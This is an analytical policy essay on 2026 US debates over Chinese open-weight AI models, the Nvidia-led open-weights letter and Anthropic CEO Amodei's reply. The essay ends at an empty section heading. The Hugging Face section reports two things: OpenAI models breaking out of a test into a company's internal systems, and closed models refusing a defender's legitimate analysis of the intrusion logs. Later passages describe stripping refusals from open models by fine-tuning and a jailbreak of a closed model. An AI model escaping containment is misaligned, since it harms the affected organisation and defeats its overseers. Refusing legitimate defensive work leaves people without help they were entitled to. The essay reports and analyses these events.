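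The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and Commerce is likely to refuse one. A listing would have made it harder for a lab to buy American technology and might have deterred cautious customers. By itself, it would not have removed any models from American servers, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and a person who downloads published weights sends it nothing. Zhipu is on the list, and its weights are still public. Axios' sources nevertheless expected a listing to cut off American access to the labs' models.

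The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered publishing a security advisory about the Chinese labs. An advisory would not have been binding, but it could have deterred banks and other regulated companies, which would find it hard to defend using a model after an official warning if something went wrong. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had since joined OpenAI, predicted in July 2026 that the administration would choose this kind of pressure over a ban. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He warned against also scaring the big cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

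The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A host probably could not have given that guarantee. The House committees say that Chinese models can have security weaknesses that ordinary evaluations miss, and cite researchers who found that some of these models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. In practice, the order would have been close to a ban on hosting, and would have affected arrangements like Airbnb's with its American provider.

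In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models. This was potentially the most far-reaching option, because those powers can cover the technology Americans use as well as what they export. The rules would have been hard to enforce, because a model can be altered and renamed.

All four could have protected law-abiding companies from a faulty or compromised model, but not from criminals who had downloaded the same weights. The House committees' own example is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

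None of the measures took effect in 2025. Axios' sources attribute this to officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, and name the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as an influential voice. Trade policy also held up additions to the Entity List. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but that Commerce had never published the additions. People familiar with the matter said Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By 26 June the bureau had gone eight months without adding anyone, the longest such gap since 2008, according to the think tank CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Because the DeepSeek listing had already been approved, Commerce could revive it whenever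 relations with China allowed.

### The push for restrictions in July 2026

Officials returned to the subject before K3 came out. On 14 July a senior White House official told reporters there was "plenty of ongoing work" on open models (Semafor, *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*, 2026). A day later Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, described weeks of rumours in the capital. One option was to label the models a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon had already done with Anthropic. By then the people who had blocked the earlier measures had less influence. Sacks had given up his post as AI czar in March, and Krishnan had left too.

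K3 made the question urgent, but officials disagreed on the answer. "It’s not an argument with two sides, it’s an argument with ten sides," one told WIRED. Bessent was perhaps the most aggressive, threatening sanctions over the alleged copying of Fable 5, and Cairncross also took a hard line. Lutnick was looking for ways to encourage American labs to release their own open-weight models. Sacks, still close to the president, wanted the government to leave the market alone.

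The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that Bessent, Lutnick and chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks on the options, including the cloud ban. Such a ban could have affected companies such as Airbnb far more than an Entity List designation would have. An earlier Times report, covered in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, said the White House preferred to ban particular models.

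The industry responded quickly. On 22 July a group of 179 start-ups told the administration that losing foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta agreed on a common case in private calls and messages, and the open-weights letter followed on 24 July. The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The letter was probably not the only reason, since Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and industry officials did not expect tough measures before then.

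### Who was lobbying for a ban

Several people openly accused the closed labs of wanting open-weight models restricted. Sacks wrote on 19 July that the leading labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat. Bill Gurley, a former venture capitalist, wrote in the Washington Post that lobbyists wanted the government to treat open models as a security threat. In the remarks the press quoted, none of the three identified a meeting, document or lobbyist.

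The more specific claims came from anonymous sources. One source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months, but did not say which labs. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. It had spoken to more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry, though it is unclear how many of them backed this claim.

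Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had taken part in no conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His denial did not cover the rest of the company. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but it had written to lawmakers accusing the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, had called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". Those complaints concern how Chinese companies build their models, and stopping illicit distillation would not require a ban on using the models.

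No document or named witness in this reporting ties Anthropic to a request for a ban on open-weight models. The Times' account comes closest, but it concerns restrictions on Chinese competitors. Anthropic could have asked for those restrictions, and Amodei's denial that he ever advocated a ban on open-weight models in general could still be true.

### From a ban to disclosure

The testing framework that officials finished in August left out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the use of Chinese models was "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately. Congress took a milder approach in early September, advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in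 open-source AI race* (2026).

On 8 September three security agencies, including the NSA, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. The advisory was the closest the government came to issuing the warning it had shelved in 2025. Despite the Entity List threat, Commerce had listed no open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

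The administration was more willing to restrict what Chinese companies could use than what American companies could. On 16 November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. For American companies using Chinese models, it was considering only a disclosure requirement. Two days later, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb declare on their websites that they used Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support.

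The House committees published their report on 20 November, hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government work (Bot Mutiny and Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also urged Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). The proposed bar is much narrower than the ideas of 2025 and would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. By early December it was still only a recommendation.

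The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's experience suggests that models are easier to replace, at least for now. The company told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

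## The open-weights letter and who signed it

The open-weights letter of 24 July is three pages long and never mentions China, although the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 only a week earlier. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) points out that the signatories appealed to American competitiveness. Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter.

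The letter, which Nvidia published, begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose pioneers let anyone study and change their code while companies kept theirs secret. Most of the internet now depends on such software, as do parts of the US military. The signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice about AI.

### Access, competition and customer control

The economic case starts with access, because a start-up, a university or a public body can build on an open-weight model without training its own or paying a frontier developer's price for every task. The signatories expect organisations to keep the most capable models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones for everything else. Two weeks before the letter, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were already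 moving to cheaper open-source models. But open weights do not guarantee a low price, and K3 was not especially cheap.

The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition among developers, because many companies can adapt and sell the same model. They think sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications will then compete more too, which will lower prices and spread the gains from AI more widely.

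The signatories also argue that customers gain control, because they avoid depending on a single provider and keep the value of what they build. The June shutdown of Fable 5 was the best recent example of that dependence, but the signatories did not cite it. Anthropic disputes little in this part of the letter. Amodei called less capable open models "a public good" in his reply, Axios reported.

### Security and distillation

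The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition. They argue that attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.

The signatories also claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it, much as programmers do with open-source code. If a country relies on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

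In the letter's last argument, the signatories defend distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They propose targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful extraction from closed models, but do not say what makes extraction unlawful. For example, they leave open whether it would be enough to break a closed model's terms of service, which may forbid customers to train rival models on its answers. Willison thought the defence of distillation was the only surprising part of the letter.

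### What the signatories asked for and left out

The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not say when restrictions would no longer be premature, name a level of ability above which developers should keep weights private, or ask anyone to test a model before its release. They do mention evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but as benefits of openness.

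The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but much harder to defend for open weights, because by the time someone has demonstrated the harm, the weights are already on many people's machines. The signatories' own concession about tracing and reversing modified versions weakens their argument.

The letter's only specific example of misuse is cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders can use the same model for opposite ends. It does not discuss biological weapons, which Amodei raised in his reply. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, so the argument about defenders needs further support before it applies to biology.

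The letter also treats American and Chinese models alike. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) called it general enough to read in several ways, and readers can take it as a defence of American developers or of everyone's freedom to use K3. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, saw a problem for the letter's patriotic message, because Xi Jinping had also argued for openness and against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI at a conference in Shanghai a week earlier.

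### The Hugging Face case

The best evidence for the signatories' security argument came from Hugging Face, a signatory that runs the main site for sharing open models. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face first tried using closed frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

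Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The attacker's data and the passwords and keys in the log never left its systems. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that Hugging Face tried American models first and had not set out to use a Chinese one.

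This is good evidence that safety filters can stop a defender from using a model in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need models as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face even though it was well behind the best American models at hacking. The company needed a model that would not refuse its requests and that it could run without sending sensitive data to another company.

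A closed developer can solve part of this problem by lifting its filters for defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. But an organisation would need approval before the attack began, and it would still have to send its logs to the developer.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it, and added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks went further when he cited the incident on 19 July and wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His conclusion would justify looser filters on closed models, which would help defenders without anyone publishing weights.

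### Safeguards that anyone can remove

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no outside company could block Hugging Face's requests. An attacker who downloads the model has the same freedom, and can remove any remaining refusals by fine-tuning it. This is the main objection to the signatories' security argument, and in the letter they concede only that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

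Nvidia addressed the objection three days later, when it launched an alliance of companies to promote open AI for cyber defence. *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* acknowledges that people can strip the guardrails from open models and calls this a real risk. Nvidia replies that closed systems have such risks too, and that keeping weights private will not stop determined attackers. The June jailbreak of Fable 5 supports the point about closed systems. But most attackers are less determined or less skilled than Amazon's researchers, and a filter that stops those attackers is useful even if experts can get past it.

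Whether publishing a model helps defenders depends largely on what attackers already have. If attackers can already download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, keeping similar models from defenders only makes defence harder. The signatories argue as if attackers always had such a model. But if none is public, the first developer to publish one gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders have to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start in that situation.

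The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. A security flaw in a web server endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network endangers the hospital, and the attacker has no reason to switch to a safer version.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The letter had 25 signatories on Friday 24 July, and OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among them. By Saturday the list had grown to 35 and included OpenAI, according to *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A day later it had reached 50, and the new signatories included Google and the chipmaker AMD, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026).

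Amazon signed a little later, by Tuesday 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Its earlier absence had prompted a theory, which IT之家 attributed to *Forbes*, that the company was protecting its investment in Anthropic. The investment can explain a delay of a few days at most. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and the total passed 270 the next day. Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

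Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have explained why it missed the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the first day that he was "glad to see" the support for open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. He also wanted America to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, published by a Chinese financial news site. The same article interpreted OpenAI's absence as commercial strategy rather than disagreement. OpenAI signed soon afterwards.

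Google's leaders explained their support but not its timing. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) reports statements from two of them. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, said the company had "long benefited from open source". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said people had downloaded its open-weight Gemma models more than 300 million times. Google executives had also joined the private discussions before the letter, so the company probably never opposed it and may just have needed more time to approve the text.

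The letter was also easy to sign because it does not commit signatories to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google could keep selling closed models.

The final list includes SpaceX but not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Musk announced in February that xAI would merge into SpaceX, so SpaceX's signature covers xAI. SpaceX was not among the first 25 signatories either, although Musk gave the letter his "full support" that day.

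The final list of signatories to Nvidia's letter includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic is the only large American AI developer that did not sign, so calling it the "only frontier lab" to decline is accurate if the term means a large American developer. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller American developer, joined Nvidia's alliance but is also not on the letter's list.

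### What the signatories sell

Nvidia has the most obvious interest. It sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more organisations run their own. In March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the business around them, according to 吕's article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026). Developers who build on models designed for Nvidia's hardware are likely to keep buying it.

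Microsoft profits from both closed and open models. It is OpenAI's largest shareholder, and its cloud business, Azure, rents computers to customers who run open models. 吕 describes Microsoft's signature as a hedge against depending on one closed supplier, and says Meta's free models make it harder for closed rivals to charge high prices. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back many start-ups that could never afford to train a large model.

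Other early signatories build, host or use open models. Mistral develops them and Hugging Face distributes them. Replit makes a coding tool, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. DoorDash, which joined later, used many Chinese models, so a ban would have affected its operations. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. These companies were asking the government to protect something they used or sold, and they risked little if closed models lost customers.

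The companies that joined later had more mixed interests. Amazon rents out computers for running open models and is Anthropic's largest investor. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok, but Anthropic is also its customer. SpaceX's stock market prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Google develops the open-weights Gemma models and rents out cloud computing, but it sells its best models as closed services.

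OpenAI had the most to lose because, like Anthropic, it was preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of its closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* warned that abundant open models could turn AI into a commodity and squeeze both companies' profit margins. It added that restrictions could also hurt them by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption. Simple self-interest therefore does not explain OpenAI's signature, but the signature is not strong evidence of conviction either, since the company gave up so little by signing.

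### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on Monday 27 July, the day Amodei published his reply. Its members build and share open tools for cyber defence, and Nvidia wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia used the Hugging Face incident as its main example and concluded that defenders need open models at the frontier. This was a stronger claim than Hugging Face had made.

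The launch statement fills some of the letter's gaps. In it, Nvidia calls for strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs, but does not say who should evaluate a model before release or what should happen if the model fails. Nvidia opposes only "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems, which does not rule out a narrower limit on the most dangerous ones.

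On 4 August the Linux Foundation asked for comments on guidelines that alliance members had drafted for sharing information about AI security incidents. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the organisers would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. The scheme is closer to a working safety measure than anything in the letter, although it too begins after something has gone wrong.

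Many of the members' technical contributions are modest. Cisco released small models that help locate known flaws in code, Mistral a safety classifier, and Amazon software that limits what an AI agent may do, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Restricting only the most capable open-weight models would leave nearly all of this work unaffected. The developer Cognition also published an evaluation showing that further training can reduce the risks in products built on open models. Such training is possible because anyone with the weights can change how a model behaves, which is also what worries critics.

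OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out of the alliance at its launch, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when Amazon joined. Nvidia later added Amazon to the membership list in its launch statement, but the list still does not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and there is no sign that Anthropic ever joined. Anthropic was therefore much less isolated here than it was over the letter.

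## Anthropic's three days of silence and Amodei's reply

Anthropic said nothing in public about the open-weights letter for three days. When Google followed OpenAI in signing on Sunday 26 July, Anthropic became the only one of the three leading closed-model developers that had not signed. Amazon also signed, although Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said that elements of the letter "need further definition over time", according to Capital Brief.

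The suspicion Anthropic faced that weekend predated the letter. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) covered critics, including David Sacks, who thought rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The critics were then targeting both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic faced the charge alone after OpenAI signed the letter.

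### The critics and the defenders

Sacks wrote on X that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" now favoured open-source AI. He said of Anthropic, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source," and told other companies to watch it "like a hawk". Bill Gurley thought the company was reluctant because open models threatened its commercial strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model start-up 01.AI, wrote that the absentees were "far more interesting" than the signatories, and tagged Claude. The Next Web collected all three remarks on Monday 27 July. The three men inferred a motive from the missing signature, and none cited anything Anthropic had done that week.

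Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which had signed the letter, was milder. He told Fox Business on Monday that he was "not anti-Anthropic" and did not oppose all closed models, but that "you have to compete on the battlefield". He mainly objected to banning American companies from using Chinese models. Foreign companies would keep using the models that American companies had lost, which he called "complete insanity". Karp also had a stake in open-weight models, since Palantir was building a government platform on them with Nvidia. Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* notes that Amodei's reply came hours after the interview. Like Karp, Amodei opposed such a ban in his reply.

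Few outsiders defended Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company in a similar quarrel nine months earlier, after Sacks had accused it of regulatory capture. There is no sign that he did so again in July. The liveliest defence came from Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that since Nvidia's Jensen Huang now believed in open source, he looked forward to open-source releases of Nvidia's chip drivers and of CUDA, the software that most programs for its chips depend on. He made the same joke about Microsoft, Windows and Office. *奉劝Anthropic* (佘, 2026), a hostile opinion column on a Chinese news site, reports these posts and a retort from the AI researcher Andrew Ng that Anthropic could stay closed but should not stop others from being open. Schrittwieser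 had a point about the signatories' consistency, but it does not bear on whether open weights are dangerous.

The Next Web's article, time-stamped 2:44 p.m. on Monday, was the most substantial criticism of the silence, but it was soon out of date. The site's report of Amodei's reply, Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, is stamped 12:06 a.m. on Tuesday, so the reply appeared in the nine hours between them. The earlier article also defended Anthropic better than most of its supporters had, by arguing that a company can want to sell access to a model it controls without wanting anyone to publish such a model. The Next Web complained that Anthropic had not drawn this distinction itself. Amodei came close to drawing it when he stressed that nobody can withdraw released weights, but he did not mention the June order or answer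 the comparison with it.

### Two fears that a ban would not address

Amodei wrote the reply, "Our position on open-weights models", in the first person, and Anthropic published it as company policy. He addressed one proposal, a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and judged it against two "nightmare scenarios" from an essay he had published in January.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the developer publishes the weights or on which software an American company chooses. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the security ministry. A ban on open weights would not affect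 that model because the developer would never release it to the public.

The second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open weights may make this worse because developers lose control of a model once they release it. PPC Land reports that he quoted Britain's AI Security Institute in a footnote to support this. But a ban would restrict the wrong people, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal can download K3 even if the law bars companies like Airbnb from using it. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and wrote that this "has never been my goal".

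The argument is sound but incomplete. A ban would not even cost the Chinese developers much revenue, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid them. But Amodei's post leaves out a third danger, that an American company might build a faulty or compromised Chinese model into something important. This worried some officials and later the House committees. It would put legitimate businesses and their customers at risk, and a ban would protect them. Amodei may think the danger is small or that testing would deal with it.

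### Chips, distillation and testing

Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He calls the restrictions the most direct way to prevent the first danger. They would also help indirectly with the second, by slowing the training of models that American law cannot reach.

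The second measure is action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei called for government "policy interventions to deter this behavior" but did not specify any. In a footnote summarised by PPC Land, he explained why Anthropic cannot solve the problem alone. The company bans the accounts it catches, but it often identifies them only after much of the copying is done, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts.

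The third is mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The requirement would cover both open and closed models, including Anthropic's. Amodei cited with approval industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wanted the tests to establish whether open weights add to the danger and whether developers can reduce it. He accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need Beijing's cooperation. He thought cooperation might be possible on biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them.

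### Where Amodei and the signatories disagree

Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to the AI economy, give customers more control and, "at least for some use cases", strengthen competition. He also endorsed the signatories' call for targeted legal and commercial measures on distillation, and said he was asking for the same thing. But the signatories were more protective of distillation than that suggests, and neither side said where lawful use ends, so they may disagree once a law is drafted.

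Amodei rejected two claims: that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. The word "necessarily" was his. The signatories had said only that openness may be an important path to safety and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, which is a weaker claim than saying defenders will have the advantage. Both sides were guessing about whether openness would improve safety on balance, and they differed mainly over which guess should guide policy until there was better evidence.

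Amodei illustrated the second objection with biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would then need years even in the best case, for which he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Giving both sides the same model would not make the contest equal, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to identify the virus, develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it to whole populations. A model can speed up only some of those steps.

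In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says he is less afraid of AI-assisted bioterrorism because most bioterrorists are bad at it. By his reading of Wikipedia's list, the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of such attacks long before it multiplies it a thousandfold, and he thinks the first small AI-assisted attack would frighten governments into banning dangerous models. But he acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

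Open weights complicate Alexander's argument, because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. His argument mostly holds if progress is gradual, since those models will be only modestly dangerous, but the ban would come too late if a developer had already published a much more capable one. Amodei's example is therefore a good reason to test models for biological risk before release. It is weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws.

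### Masnick's objection to the three measures

Two days later, Mike Masnick, founder of the technology policy blog Techdirt (2026), published the strongest criticism of the post. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, he argued that Amodei opposed a ban but wanted to outlaw the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. If Masnick is right, Amodei's denial is accurate but not very reassuring to people who rely on open models.

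Masnick criticized chip controls least. He thought the policy had problems of its own but noted that it was older than this dispute and "isn't aimed at a business model". It could still have a large effect on open models, because the best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese and Moonshot was already short of computing power. If chip controls worked as Amodei hopes, Moonshot's next Kimi model would be weaker or later, which would hurt American companies that build on such models. That harm would be a side effect, though, since the controls would apply equally to a Chinese developer that kept its weights private, and would leave Nvidia, Google and other American developers of open models free to train whatever they could afford. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions another common objection, that cutting off sales mainly helps China's own chip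 industry grow.

Masnick was harshest about Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation. He argued that a test catches a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so once testing is in place, the crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. This answers Amodei's second fear well. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly because of his first, that China would grow stronger, and an American safety test would do nothing about a model that Beijing kept for its army.

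Amodei's own text contains a better objection. He fears that China will build *more powerful* models than the United States, but he also writes that distillation cannot produce equal or superior ones and at most brings China to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, distillation alone could not bring about the outcome he fears most. He could reply that a lead of a few months is small, or that China can use the computing power it saves for its own research. Either reply would make the crackdown a way to preserve an American lead, from which Anthropic would also profit. This does not prove that the crackdown is a pretext, but of the three measures, it is the one with the weakest security argument from Amodei and the strongest commercial benefit for his company.

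How much the crackdown would damage open models depends on how much they benefit from copying closed ones, which is in dispute. Masnick doubted that K3 could have gained much from Fable 5, which had been on sale for such a short time. He agreed that testing was important, but feared that a legal requirement would turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies could manage. The exemption for less capable models addresses this concern for most start-ups and universities, but not for a small company whose model reaches the threshold. Amodei also did not say whether someone who modifies a tested open model would have to submit it for testing again. If every altered version needed a new test, much of the freedom that makes open weights useful would disappear.

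### Whether an open-weight model could pass

Masnick worried about the cost of testing, but the bigger problem for open-weight models is that a test with the safeguards on would measure protections an attacker could easily remove. People outside Anthropic can reach Fable 5 only through its classifiers, so a tester can reasonably examine the model and its classifiers together, and pass it if the combination is safe enough.

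A serious test would therefore have to examine an open model with its refusals removed, since a determined user could remove them. The model could pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability to begin with. If two developers submitted identical weights, one to sell access through a website and the other to offer them for download, the tester could properly approve the first and reject the second. Amodei's rule formally treats open and closed models alike, but above some level of ability it would effectively ban publishing weights unless developers found safeguards that survive alteration.

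Whether that level is near depends on where the government sets it. If the limit had been the hacking ability of the strongest American models, K3 would probably have passed in July, when it was still well behind them. The Zhipu model that roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits in September should have failed by the standard Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview in the spring.

Alexander found the same ambiguity in the post. Amodei praised open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Alexander thought Amodei had left readers "to draw the obvious conclusion". Amodei was careful to write that Anthropic was not advocating a ban on open-weight models "as a category", which is consistent with a rule that blocks the most capable ones.

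He did not think failure was inevitable, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio on modular training strategies that might make open models safer. To change the result of a test, such a method would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the published weights and make it expensive to train back in. Refusals added at the end of training do not do this. If the method worked without making the model worse for other uses, a developer could publish a model that was highly capable in most subjects but of little help with biological viruses. Hacking would be harder to separate, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

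The test would also have the problem that Amodei saw in a ban. American law could stop Meta or Nvidia, but not Moonshot, from publishing a model that failed. Washington could forbid American companies to use the Chinese model, but by Amodei's own reasoning that would not stop criminals. This is presumably why he said that testing must be global. Until China joined, the rule would restrain American developers of open models most and leave the strongest open weights to Chinese developers, which is close to what the letter's signatories feared. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's proposals and concluded that regulators should concentrate on capability, risk and controls they can enforce, and that institutions must also adapt to the wide availability of powerful AI tools. Adapting would matter most if China did not join.

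### The reception and Anthropic's position since

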